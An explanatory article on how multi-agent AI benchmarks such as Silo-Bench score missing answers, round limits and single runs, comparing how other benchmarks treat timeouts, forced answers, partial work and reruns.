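# Missing answers, round limits and single runs in multi-agent AI benchmarks

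## How a multi-agent benchmark turns a run into a score

A multi-agent benchmark is a set of test tasks that several AI agents have to solve together. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out whether a group of agents can exchange information and reach a correct answer, and they usually report the result as a percentage. Software turns the agents' behaviour into that percentage, and its designers have to decide when to stop a group that is still talking, what to record for an agent that never submits an answer, and how many times to repeat the run. These choices can change the score even when the agents work together equally well.

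*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a good running example because it states its choices on missing answers, round limits and single runs in one paragraph of an appendix. The benchmark is named for information silos, as each agent sees only its own slice of the data and cannot solve the task from that slice. The motive is practical, since a language model can read only so much text at once. Splitting a large input among many copies of the model gets around that limit, provided the copies can put the pieces back together.

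### Agents, harness and configurations

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an AI agent as a system that operates autonomously towards a goal. It uses tools, makes one decision after another in a loop, and determines for itself how to complete the task. A Silo-Bench agent is a language model with very few tools. It can communicate with the other agents, pass, or submit an answer.

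The *harness* is the software that starts the agents, passes their messages, enforces limits, collects answers and computes the score. The glossary in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines two kinds. An evaluation harness runs the test from end to end, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. An agent harness handles inputs and tool calls so that a model can act as an agent. Here *harness* covers both, because in a multi-agent benchmark the same program may well carry the messages, stop the run and grade it.

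A *configuration* is one combination of model, number of agents and communication method. A *run* is one execution of one task under one configuration. Anthropic calls a run a "trial".

Zhang and colleagues tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B), using the same model for every agent in a team. Teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents and communicated in one of three ways. In peer-to-peer messaging, an agent sends each message to one other agent, addressed by number. In broadcast, each message goes to all the other agents. In the shared file system, agents send no messages but read and write files in a common store. The researchers ran each of the 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 configurations once on each of 30 tasks, for a total of 1,620 runs.

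The tasks are small algorithmic problems, ten at each of three levels, and the levels differ in how much communication an efficient solution needs:

- Level I tasks are aggregations, such as finding the largest number in the whole dataset. Each agent reduces its share to one figure and somebody collects the figures, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents, N.
- Level II tasks depend mostly on neighbours. The prefix-sum task asks for the running total at every position in a long list, so each agent needs the total that the agents before it have accumulated, and N − 1 messages along a chain are enough.
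- At Level III, any agent's output may depend on anyone's data, as in sorting a list whose pieces lie scattered over the team. The amount of communication grows at least with N log N, and at worst with N².

A program draws the data for each task at random and computes the correct answer at the same time, so scoring requires no human or AI judge. The total input grows with the number of agents, so each agent's share stays the same size.

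### One run, round by round

In the task of finding the largest number, the harness draws N × k random integers, splits them into N shares of k, and stores the true maximum. Each agent receives a prompt with its agent number, the team size, the task, its share of the data and the list of available actions. No agent gets a role such as manager or worker. To discourage premature answers, Zhang and colleagues included a sentence in the prompt saying that no single agent has sufficient information to solve the task. The prompt also includes an instruction to submit the final answer "when confident". The printed template doesn't mention a limit on rounds.

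A *round* is one cycle in which every active agent reads its messages and acts one or more times. All agents act in parallel, and a message sent in round r arrives only at the start of round r + 1. Because of this delay, every plan needs a minimum number of rounds. If all agents treat agent 0 as the collector from the start, finding and submitting the overall maximum takes three rounds. The others send agent 0 their local maxima in round 1, agent 0 compares them and sends back the result in round 2, and the others read it and submit in round 3. With broadcast, two rounds are enough because every agent can announce its local maximum in round 1 and work out the overall maximum in round 2. Any confusion about who collects what adds rounds.

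Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about when a write to the shared files becomes visible. They describe it as visible immediately to any later read in one passage, but only from the next round in two others. The next-round version fits the rest of the design better.

An agent with nothing more to do in a round can call wait() to move to the next round. Despite its name, the call does not wait for any particular message. An agent that never calls wait() moves on automatically once it has used all its allowed actions.

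An agent submits its answer by calling submit_result. Only this call puts an answer on record, so an agent that sends the right number to every other agent but never makes the call has no recorded answer. After the call, the harness never activates the agent again or delivers messages to it, so the agent cannot correct its answer or reply to another agent that still needs its data.

The run ends when every agent has submitted an answer or when it reaches the *round budget*, a maximum of 100 rounds. If it reaches the budget first, the run ends in a *timeout*, and every agent that has not submitted gets a *null answer*, an empty value in place of an answer. In *AgentsNet* (2025), another multi-agent test, agents instead stop exchanging messages after a fixed number of rounds, and the harness then asks each one for its final answer.

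Limits in different harnesses also measure different things. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a builder cap time, messages, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), cost or "turns". UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines a turn as a single output from a model. A Silo-Bench round is much larger because it can include an activation of every agent, and each activation can include several actions. With 100 agents, 100 rounds allow up to 10,000 activations.

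### From answers to a percentage

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, the preprint of the same paper with its eleven authors in a different order, define the success rate of a run as

S = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = y*]

where ŷᵢ is the answer that agent i submitted, y* is the correct answer, and the bracket counts 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ. The sum runs over all N agents. S is therefore the share of agents in the team with a correct answer, and the success rate for a configuration is the average of S over its 30 runs, one for each task.

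The name "success rate" is a little misleading, since a reader could easily take it to mean the share of runs that succeeded. In the paper, a task instance is successful only when S = 1, meaning every agent is right. This is *unanimous success*, and in large teams the two measures can differ greatly. If 99 of 100 agents submit the correct maximum and one submits something else, S is 0.99 and the run fails the unanimous test.

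Both of these are all-or-nothing for the individual agent. To give credit for a nearly correct answer, the authors add a *partial correctness score*,

P = (1/N) Σ qᵢ

in which qᵢ is a quality grade between 0 and 1 for agent i. The grade depends on the level. At Level I an agent gets credit if its figure lies within a tolerance of the truth. At Level II the grade is the fraction of elements that the agent computed correctly in its own segment, and at Level III it is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence relative to the whole. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap P − S as performance lost when agents put together information they already have, as opposed to performance lost in communication. An agent without an answer has nothing to grade, so its qᵢ is presumably zero. In that case a null answer lowers P and S alike and leaves no trace in the gap.

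The remaining measures are token consumption, communication density and relative coordination cost. Token consumption is the amount of text the agents generate per round. Communication density is the number of messages divided by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs of agents, so a value of 1 means that each agent sent every other agent one message on average. Relative coordination cost compares the team with a single agent that received all the data and answered directly. It is 1 minus the ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's, so any rule about missing answers that changes the team's success rate also changes this measure.

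The paper's opening figure shows how to score a run in which three agents have to sort a list. One answer has a tick and two have crosses, and one of the crosses apparently stands for a null answer. The success rate is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 33.3%, and the run does not count as a unanimous success. The success rate would be the same if the agent that gave no answer had submitted a badly sorted list instead.

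Two other quantities would change. The *submission rate*, the share of agents that submitted any answer, is two in three with the null answer and three in three without it. The *accuracy among submitters*, which leaves out null answers, is one in two with the null answer and one in three without it. A team in which one agent submits nothing and half the submitted answers are right therefore gets the same headline score as a team in which every agent answers and most answers are wrong.

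### What the three conventions buy and what they leave open

Zhang and colleagues list their execution parameters in the appendix. Each configuration gets at most 100 communication rounds, and agents that have not submitted by then receive "a null answer counted as incorrect". Because computing power was limited, they ran each configuration once, "with fixed random seeds for data generation". All three choices are defensible, and a builder with a finite budget could easily make the same ones.

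There is a stronger case for counting a null answer as incorrect than for ignoring it. The agents' job is to deliver an answer, and an agent that delivers none has failed at that job. Ignoring null answers would also reward silence, because a team of 100 in which one agent submitted the right number and 99 submitted nothing would score 100%. Inspect produces nearly the same result, since it still scores a test item that hits a limit, "nearly always as 'incorrect'" according to UK AISI.

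But S alone doesn't show why an answer is missing. An agent that never learned the largest number adds zero to the sum, and so does an agent that had it by round 5 and spent the other 95 rounds asking for confirmation. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to put such a team to work, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as a measure of coordination, because the two agents failed at different things.

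A multi-agent benchmark needs some limit on rounds. UK AISI warns that a model can get "stuck" on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, and that a command can hang indefinitely. In Silo-Bench, one stuck agent would keep the run going forever, because without a round limit the run ends only when every agent has submitted. A single limit for all configurations is also easy to state and treats every model alike. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes comparability and cost control among the design principles it recommends to evaluators.

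The same round limit leaves some teams with more spare rounds than others. Two agents can tell each other everything they know in round 1 and submit in round 2. If 100 agents solve the prefix-sum task by passing a running total down the line, one agent per round, the last agent receives it at the start of round 100 and has only that round to submit. Other plans are faster, such as having every agent broadcast its local total at the start. But Zhang and colleagues list the chain as optimal for Level II, in the sense that it needs few messages, and a team that used it would run out of time if it wasted a single round. So for any timeout, the reader needs to know whether the agents had stopped making progress or were still working toward an answer.

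Zhang and colleagues ran everything once because of the cost. They put the compute at roughly 500 GPU-hours or more "for each experiment" on a cluster of GH200 chips. They also describe the study as 1,620 experiments, which taken literally would come to over 800,000 GPU-hours, so "experiment" in the compute estimate may mean something larger than a single run. Either way, a second pass would double the cost. Repeated runs are expensive for other agent benchmarks too. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on one pass for nine models, and eight passes would cost about $320,000. With a fixed budget, repeating runs also means testing less. If Zhang and colleagues had run everything three times, they could have covered only 540 combinations of task and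 configuration instead of 1,620.

Silo-Bench fixes its seeds, the starting values for random number generation, so a second run would give the agents the same numbers to sort or add. The agents could still send each other different messages and reach a different result, because the models ran at their default temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. Its guide therefore recommends several trials per test item, as many as the budget allows. The guide deals mainly with simpler tests than agent evaluations, but many of its practices carry over, and Anthropic gives the same advice for agents for the same reason.

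In a team of agents, a chance difference in one early message can change what all the other agents do. If researchers run a task only once, a team that finds the largest number in half of its attempts, and agrees on a wrong one in the rest, is scored as either a complete success or a complete failure on that task, depending on chance.

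## Why an agent ends a run without an answer

In Silo-Bench, every agent that has not called submit_result by the end of round 100 gets the same null answer, whatever the reason. It may have spent 90 rounds checking a result it already had, or sent the right number to the whole team without calling submit_result. The harness may have failed to read its submission, its messages may have exceeded the amount of text the model can process, or a server may have crashed. In a team, an agent may also be waiting for data from a teammate that has already submitted and left.

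Zhang and colleagues do not report how many null answers their 1,620 runs produced, or what caused them. Most evidence on causes comes from tests of single agents, so it has little bearing on agents that wait for one another.

### Checking, waiting and never submitting

An agent that already has the answer can keep asking one teammate after another to confirm it, because nothing in the harness prompts it to submit. It can also call wait() in every round for a message that no one will send.

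Zhang and colleagues found checking in 98.7% of successful runs and 95.9% of failed ones, so it is not a fault in itself. In one successful run, each of ten agents confirmed its understanding with two neighbours before submitting, and the researchers credit this habit with preventing conflicting answers. Checking becomes a problem when an agent has all the data it needs and its answer no longer changes, but it still doesn't submit.

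Failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, averaging 12.7 rounds against 8.3, but that is still far below the 100-round limit. If the average counts each timeout as 100 rounds, fewer than one failed run in eight can have timed out, because a larger share would push the average above 12.7 even if all the other failed runs had ended in round 1. However, the figure is an average of "rounds to completion", so it may leave out runs that never completed.

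An agent or a whole team can also have the answer but fail to report it. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a test in which five agents with private calendars have to agree on a 20-minute meeting. The agents in this run kept a record of proposed and rejected times. Four voted for 08:00 on day 4, when everyone was free, but the fifth replied with only the day and time. The agent leading the discussion did not count this as a vote and kept the slot on its pending list, and the run ended after five rounds with the result "no_slot".

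In another run on the same calendars, the agents kept no such record and repeatedly proposed times that clashed with somebody's calendar. This run also ended in "no_slot", although only the other team had found a valid time. When Chu and colleagues added a formal voting step, the agents settled on 08:00 in round 3. The researchers offer the comparison as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often teams lose an answer this way.

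A model may also announce an action and then not take it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group from the one behind Silo-Bench, looked for such cases in single agents. It ran the model Kimi K2.7 with four general-purpose agent harnesses on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days. It counted responses in which the model's reasoning announced an action but the response contained neither an action nor any visible text. At least one such response occurred in 40.5% of attempts with Pi CLI, 6.75% with Codex CLI, and none with OpenCode or DeepAgents.

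Kimi also scored only about 12 out of 100 with Pi CLI and Codex CLI, compared with 70 with OpenCode and 59 with DeepAgents. The missing actions can't account for most of this gap, because with both low-scoring harnesses, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones.

### How early submitters strand a teammate

A Silo-Bench agent can't reply after it submits, so a teammate that still needs a figure from it may be left waiting. Messages the agent sent before submitting still arrive.

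The following example is invented, not taken from the Silo-Bench logs. Three agents exchange peer-to-peer messages to find the largest number in their combined data. Agent 0's largest number is 41, agent 1's is 57 and agent 2's is 88.

- **Round 1:** Agent 0 sends 41 to both of the others. Agent 1 assumes that agent 0 will collect the figures, and sends 57 only to agent 0. Agent 2 sends 88 to both of the others.
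- **Round 2:** Agents 0 and 1 now have all three figures, and both submit 88. Agent 2 has only 41 and its own 88, so it asks agent 1 for its maximum.
- **Round 3:** Agent 2's question would arrive now, but agent 1 has submitted and the harness does not deliver it. Agent 2 finds no new messages and calls wait().
- **Rounds 4 to 100:** Agent 2 tries agent 0, then agent 1 again, and waits. No reply can come. After round 100 the harness gives it a null answer.

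The success rate is two in three, or 66.7%, and the run fails the unanimous test. Agent 2 had the largest number in its own data, but it could not rule out a larger one in agent 1's share. Agent 0 could have prevented the problem, without using an extra round, by sending agent 2 the result just before submitting.

How easily an agent gets stranded this way depends on the communication method. With broadcast, agent 1's figure would have gone to every agent, including agent 2. With the shared file system, files stay readable after their writer has submitted, so an agent is stranded only if a teammate submitted without writing down the information that agent needs. Peer-to-peer messaging carries the most risk. None of its four actions shows which agents have already submitted, so agent 2 can't easily find out that the message it is waiting for won't come.

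There is good evidence that Silo-Bench agents submit too early. Zhang and colleagues analysed the logs of about 300 runs, and the most common failure was premature submission, which they found in 112 runs. One agent in a team of 100 submitted after receiving data from only 28 agents. In 67 of the 112 runs, the team also submitted conflicting answers. The researchers suggest that one failure leads to the other, because agents that submit early can't help the team reach agreement and leave the others with incomplete information.

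They don't report whether those other agents then waited until round 100. The rules allow this, but an agent short of data could also give up and submit a guess. The same communication breakdown would then be recorded as a wrong answer instead of a null one.

The designers of a benchmark can rule out stranding. In AgentsNet, no agent can leave early because the harness collects answers only after the last round of messages. An early answer does even more damage in a MASBench reasoning task where two agents each hold part of the evidence for a question. In one run, the first agent gave a wrong final answer in its opening message, and the run ended before the second agent could send the missing evidence.

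### Unreadable output and full context windows

A harness can act on a submission only if it arrives in the expected format. If a model writes the name of the call in an ordinary sentence or leaves out a bracket, the harness has no call to execute. According to *When Agents Fail*, Codex CLI tries again when an action is malformed, while OpenCode has no external fallback for a response without an action. The same mistake by the same model can therefore leave a run without an answer in one harness but only add an extra call in another.

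An agent can also do the work but put the result where the scoring program doesn't look. AgentSkillOS, one of the benchmarks in that study, requires an agent to produce files and counts a handoff as valid only if a new file appears at an expected location. MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI scored 36 out of 100 on it. Just over a third of its attempts ended normally and produced a valid handoff, and those attempts averaged about 95. That average may overstate the model's ability, since the attempts that went smoothly may have been on easier tasks, but a reader who saw only the 36 would still badly underestimate the model.

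Sometimes the software around the model corrupts the conversation even though the model's output is fine. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) reports this problem in τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and uses tools to look up or change orders. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, where each result must match its request. In a 30-task pilot of the standard pipeline, at least 30% of Claude Haiku 4.5's trials ended with malformed sequences of requests and results. The harness reported no error, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have mistaken these trials for failures of the model.

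Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then replaced the layer that builds the conversation, without changing the tasks, tools or scoring, and saw no infrastructure errors in the next 600 trials. This points strongly to the old message layer as the cause, although the pilot was small. They describe the fault as consistent with a known class of bugs in litellm, the library that connects the pipeline to the model, but this is weaker evidence than tracing each broken trial to its cause.

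A model can also fill its *context window*, the largest amount of text it can process at once. Every message an agent receives uses some of that space. When the window is full, the model may be unable to respond, or the harness may cut old messages that contain data the agent still needs. This is unlikely to have caused null answers in Silo-Bench, where the models had 128,000-token windows and no window was ever more than 76.9% full. Models with smaller windows would be at greater risk, and Zhang and colleagues expect that one with a 32,000-token window might need shortened input for Level III tasks with 50 or more agents.

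*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, May 2025) tested whether a single agent does better when its prompt includes its own earlier successes. The agent gets one reward, 1 or 0, when it submits its final answer. On questions about a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 33% of the time with four earlier successes in the prompt. With 16 or more, the test ran out of memory, and the results table shows "OOM" instead of a success rate. A zero would have looked as if the extra examples had made the model fail every question. Running out of memory is a hardware failure, unlike filling the context window, but a very long prompt can cause either.

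### Faults outside the agents

Servers go down, connections drop, and a program can run out of memory while an agent is using it. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic measured how much such problems affect coding tests by running agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under different limits on computing resources. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with the most generous limits than with the tightest.

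Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under the tightest limits, 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no cap. Scores changed no more than chance would explain between the tightest limits and three times the resources, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by only another 1.6 points, so most of the 6-point gain in scores must have come from attempts that would not have crashed under the tighter limits either.

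Better limits reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and responses that exceed the output limit.

Some faults prevent a run from starting. Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure faults. A harness that recorded the other 23 as null answers and counted them as wrong could lower a score by up to 4.6 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the model.

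Zhang and colleagues ran the Silo-Bench models on their own cluster, which rules out an outage at an outside provider as the cause of their null answers. A local crash could still have caused null answers, and they don't report how many calls to the models failed.

### Telling the causes apart

Final answers are a poor guide to what went wrong. Chu and colleagues read 40 failures drawn at random from the lowest-scoring runs of MASBench's reasoning task. They classed 16 as incomplete answers, 11 as incorrect answers, 11 as format violations and 2 as drift away from the instructions. An incomplete answer lacks some required content, so it isn't a null answer. Chu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer doesn't show whether the missing information was unavailable, poorly exchanged or left out when the agent wrote its answer. A null answer provides even less evidence of the cause.

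*When Agents Fail* separates causes better because it applies two tests to every run, neither of which depends on whether the answer is correct. A run passes the first, normal termination, if the agent stopped in the ordinary way rather than timing out or crashing. It passes the second, valid handoff, if it left something the scoring program could evaluate. In VitaBench, a test with simulated customer services, a run passes both if the log gives "agent_stop" as the reason it ended and the scoring program returns a finite number. The researchers recommend looking at timeouts, recovery from errors and the agent's use of the interface when runs end abnormally, and at how the agent finishes and submits when runs end normally but leave nothing to score.

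These tests show how much timeouts can depend on the harness. Kimi K2.7 made the same 300 attempts at LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks with many tools, in each of the four harnesses. Codex CLI had no timeouts, OpenCode had 120, Pi CLI had 154 and DeepAgents had 235. The success rate was 54% with Codex CLI and 8% with DeepAgents. A reader who saw only the DeepAgents results might conclude that Kimi is too slow for these tasks. An abnormal ending also doesn't always mean that the agent failed. In 25 runs on the study's selection of SWE-bench problems, the agent fixed the software fault before the run ended abnormally.

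The two tests are not enough for a team, because an agent that keeps checking a finished answer and an agent that is waiting for a teammate that has left both time out. Telling them apart requires the messages and the round in which each agent submitted.

Silo-Bench's failure analysis doesn't separate them because it has no category for timeouts. Its categories are premature submission, computation error and consensus failure, which means that a team submitted more than one distinct answer. If the program treats a null as an answer, 99 correct answers and one null count as a consensus failure. Readers can't find the timeouts by subtraction either, because some successful runs must also have a failure label. The published counts and overlaps imply that at least 153 runs have one, but only 148 runs in the sample failed.

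The table lists the log entries that would identify each cause of a null answer, and what that cause reflects.

| Cause | What to look for in the log | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Endless checking or waiting | The agent has received all the data it needs, and keeps asking or waiting without trying to submit | Coordination, including the decision when to stop |
| Stranding by an early submitter | The agent still lacks data, and asks for it after the teammate that holds it has submitted | Coordination, made worse by the harness's rule on submitted agents |
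| Answer without a submission | The answer appears in the agent's messages or reasoning, with no call to submit | Use of the interface |
| Unreadable submission | The model's raw output contains an attempt to submit, followed by a parsing error | Use of the interface |
| Full context window | The token count reaches the limit, or the harness cuts earlier messages | Coordination if needless messages filled the window, otherwise neither |
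| Server, network or harness fault | A failed request, a crash, or a damaged conversation although the model's output was valid | Neither |

For two of these causes, it takes some judgement to decide whether the team is at fault. A small window can fill up even if a team communicates sensibly, but Zhang and colleagues trace their fullest windows to redundant broadcasts, long discussions that never converged and agents that copied entire message histories. If those had caused null answers, it would be fair to blame the team's coordination. Blame for stranding is harder to assign, because the early submitter made a coordination error, but a harness that let it answer one more question would have given the team a chance to recover.

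Error codes alone would also miss a fault like the one in τ²-bench, where the harness reported no error. To find such a fault, a researcher has to compare the model's raw output with the conversation that the software built from it. Zhang and colleagues saved the complete conversation histories, token counts and timings of all their Silo-Bench runs. They could probably identify the cause of most of their null answers from these records without rerunning anything.

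## How benchmarks score a missing answer

Silo-Bench counts a null answer as wrong. Other benchmarks force the agent to answer, list timeouts separately, grade unfinished work, repeat the run, or use another answer in its place. Two teams that behave identically can therefore get different scores. Several of the examples below test single agents, but a harness could apply the same rules to each member of a team.

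### Scoring it as zero

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistant agents get better at their tasks by remembering earlier sessions. Each session, or episode, earns a score from 0 to 1. An episode that times out or crashes gets zero, and the benchmark doesn't rerun it. The average therefore shows how much good work the agent delivered within the limits, whatever prevented the rest. Because every run gets a score, nobody can improve a result by quietly discarding bad runs.

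But a zero may have little to do with the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. PAST-Bench gave three of its agent frameworks 300 seconds per episode. It gave 1,200 seconds to Agent-Zero, in which a main agent passes parts of its task to sub-agents, because with the usual limit a "non-trivial fraction" of its runs ended before it had completed a single task. Delegation takes longer because it multiplies the number of calls to the model. With 300 seconds, Agent-Zero would have scored zeros because it was slow, and a reader could have mistaken them for a failure to remember.

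Hermes, another of the frameworks, tries a failed call to the model up to three times, while the benchmark adds no retries for ZeroClaw. A brief outage at the model's provider could therefore give ZeroClaw a zero but only delay Hermes.

Scoring a missing answer as zero can even make an agent look better. Xue and colleagues measure learning as the score with memory minus the score without it. If an agent crashes only in an episode without memory, the zero lowers its baseline and memory appears more useful than it is.

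As with Silo-Bench, the zero makes sense for a user, who gets no help from a missing answer whatever its cause, but a researcher can't tell from it why the agent failed. Even for the user, a missing answer and a wrong one are not equally bad, because the user can ask again after getting no answer but may act on a wrong one. Recording the reason next to each zero would help both the user and the researcher, and would take almost no effort.

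A benchmark can also give a missing answer full marks by mistake. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, their audit of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. In a WildClawBench task, an agent had to summarise a book chapter, but it read the file and stopped without writing anything. The harness's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks. When rescored with the check enforced, the run got zero.

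The agent had not cheated, and Shao and colleagues class the case as a fault in the grader. This is a single case from WildClawBench runs they chose for looking suspicious, so it can't show how common such faults are. They also found the opposite kind of fault in a task from another benchmark, AutoLab, where inconsistent entries in a settings file can force a score of zero no matter what the agent does.

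### Forcing an answer after the last round

After the last round, AgentsNet sends every agent a question that lists the permitted replies. In the leader election task, for example, the agents have to choose one leader, and each must answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it is the leader. If the reply has the wrong format, the harness repeats the question. *AgentsNet* reports that models gave a valid answer after at most one retry, so there are almost no null answers.

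The score then shows what the agents can answer when the conversation ends, but not how well they decide when to stop, because the harness stops them and forces an answer. This is an advantage if a researcher only wants to measure how well information spreads through a team. However, a team at work usually has to decide for itself when it knows enough.

An agent that has learned nothing must still answer, and it may be right by luck. Suppose 16 agents exchange no messages and each says "Yes" to being leader with probability 1/16. About 38% of the time, exactly one will say "Yes" and the harness will count the task as solved.

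Agents can also give matching answers without coordinating. In the consensus task, all agents must give the same value, 0 or 1. Sixteen agents that guess independently would almost never all match, but copies of one model with similar prompts may all tend to pick the same value. Every model in AgentsNet's main results scored at least as well on consensus as on any other task. The task may be easier, but a shared tendency to pick one value would also raise the scores.

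Running the same test without communication would show how much of a score comes from luck or shared habits. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) includes such a baseline for a negotiation game. Two agents share a limited stock of resources, which they need for private projects. Each can send the other up to five messages and must then submit the quantities it wants. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get zero.

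When the two agents' goals were fully compatible, pairs that could talk earned 87.2% of the best possible joint reward. Pairs that could not talk earned 56.8%, so a score of 57% in this setting would not be evidence of communication. When the goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63.2% with communication and 18.0% without it.

Forced answers helped Yao and colleagues see what went wrong, because they could compare each agent's decision with what it had said. A null answer would have left no decision to compare. In 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much, an AI judge found that an agent had abandoned a plan the two had agreed on.

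### Reporting timeouts as an outcome of their own

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave teams the very simple task of agreeing on a number. Some of their experiments included malicious agents, but in the 600 simulations described here every agent was cooperative.

The teams consisted of 4, 8 or 16 copies of one of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and none had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposed number with a short justification, and then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The researchers distinguish three outcomes:

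- **Valid consensus:** the agents voted to stop, and all of them held the same number, which was one of the starting numbers.
- **Invalid consensus:** the agents voted to stop, but they did not meet those conditions.
- **No consensus:** the run reached 50 rounds.

Only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% for teams of four to 33.3% for teams of 16. These figures may be less precise than they look, because the paper reports 25 runs per setting, while 600 runs across 12 settings (two models, three team sizes and two versions of the prompt) would mean 50.

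One version of the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, and the other did not. Although no agents were malicious, the warning lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of valid consensus from 75.4% of runs to 59.1%. Teams without the warning also needed about half as long to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues describe the failures as mostly timeouts and stalled discussions rather than wrong values, though they give no percentage for timeouts in these runs. The teams mainly had trouble with *liveness*, the distributed computing term for eventually reaching a decision, rather than *validity*, which means deciding only on an allowed value.

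If the paper had merged the two kinds of failure, readers would know only that 58.4% of runs failed. They might suspect that the agents talked each other into bad numbers and have them check each proposal more carefully. More checking could make the actual problem worse, since these teams already took too long to stop. A single failure rate also could not support Berdoz and colleagues' conclusion that the warning interferes with reaching a decision.

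The distinction also matters in practice. Software that runs such a team can detect a timeout and start again or call a person, but it can't easily detect that a team has stopped too early, because the run ends the same way as a successful one.

Separate reporting still leaves some ambiguity, because the stopping rule can turn an agreement into a timeout, and "invalid consensus" covers both disagreement and agreement on a forbidden number. A team of 16 needs 11 votes to stop. If all 16 agents hold the same valid number but only ten vote to stop, the run continues until round 50 and counts as "no consensus". If 11 agents vote to stop while one of the others holds a different number, the result is "invalid consensus". The result is also invalid if everyone agrees on 25 but nobody started with 25.

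### Grading whatever work was left

Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks that professionals have done on their computers, such as preparing a financial workbook or animating a character. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) let each agent work for up to five hours. If an agent reaches the limit, the harness stops it and the usual scoring program grades any files in the output folder, or gives a zero if the folder is empty.

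This rule suits tasks where half-finished work has some value. The score measures what the agent had produced by the deadline, whether or not the agent considered it finished. Many of the tasks also have a basic requirement, for instance that the file opens without errors. Work that fails this requirement gets zero however good the rest is, which limits the credit for a file the agent was still writing.

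The limit stopped 3.8% of runs. Those runs scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the others. Giving them zero would have lowered the overall average by only about 0.8 points, but it would have hidden the useful work many of these agents had done.

Hard tasks time out more often, so the 12.5-point gap doesn't measure how much the time limit lowered agents' scores. The limit stopped 6.4% of runs in the hardest of the three groups of tasks and 3.1% in the easiest. Within each group, the gap between stopped and other runs was smaller, at 9.4 points for the easiest tasks, 8.2 for the middle group and 5.7 for the hardest. Even these gaps don't show what the stopped agents would have scored with another hour, because some may have been close to finishing and others may have been failing from the start.

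The score for unfinished work also depends on the agent harness. With Codex, runs stopped at the deadline scored 35.1 and the rest 36.8, so the deadline seems to matter little. With Terminus, stopped runs scored 0.0 and the rest 35.8. One possible reason is that some agents save usable files as they work and others save them only at the end. An agent that saves only at the end loses everything if it is stopped at the deadline, even if it has done as much work.

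Sun and colleagues exclude timeouts from their breakdown of why agents fail because they attribute timeouts to limits of the environment rather than faults in reasoning. This is too generous to some agents, since spending five hours on a hopeless approach is also a mistake.

A task like finding the largest number has no output folder, so a harness would have to grade something else, such as the last figure an agent sent to its teammates. That figure may be provisional, because an agent that reports the largest number in its own data is not yet claiming that number is the largest overall.

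### Excluding the run and repeating it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyday Bench*, tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a product. When a timeout or an execution failure interrupted an attempt, they excluded that attempt and reran the task until they had one clean run. But if an attempt ended normally with output in the wrong format, they gave it zero on every part of the task.

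Repeating the run is the fairest rule when a fault lies outside the agent. If the harness corrupts the conversation, as it did in τ²-bench, the attempt provides very little evidence about the model, so scoring it as zero would be misleading and forcing an answer would be no better.

Timeouts are harder to score, because an agent can cause them itself. An agent might solve a task in 40 minutes in half of its attempts and make no progress in the other half before reaching the 50-minute limit. Scoring timeouts as zero gives it 50%. Repeating every interrupted attempt gives it 100%, because only the successful attempts are counted. The higher figure measures how well the agent does when it finishes, but a user would have to pay for two attempts on average and wait through the failed ones. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many attempts were discarded.

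The distortion would grow with team size. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of failing to submit, a harness that accepted only runs in which every agent submitted would discard about 2% of attempts by teams of two and 63% of attempts by teams of 100. It would also discard runs in which an agent was left waiting for a message, which is a coordination failure the benchmark ought to measure. A team that got stuck every time would never produce an accepted run.

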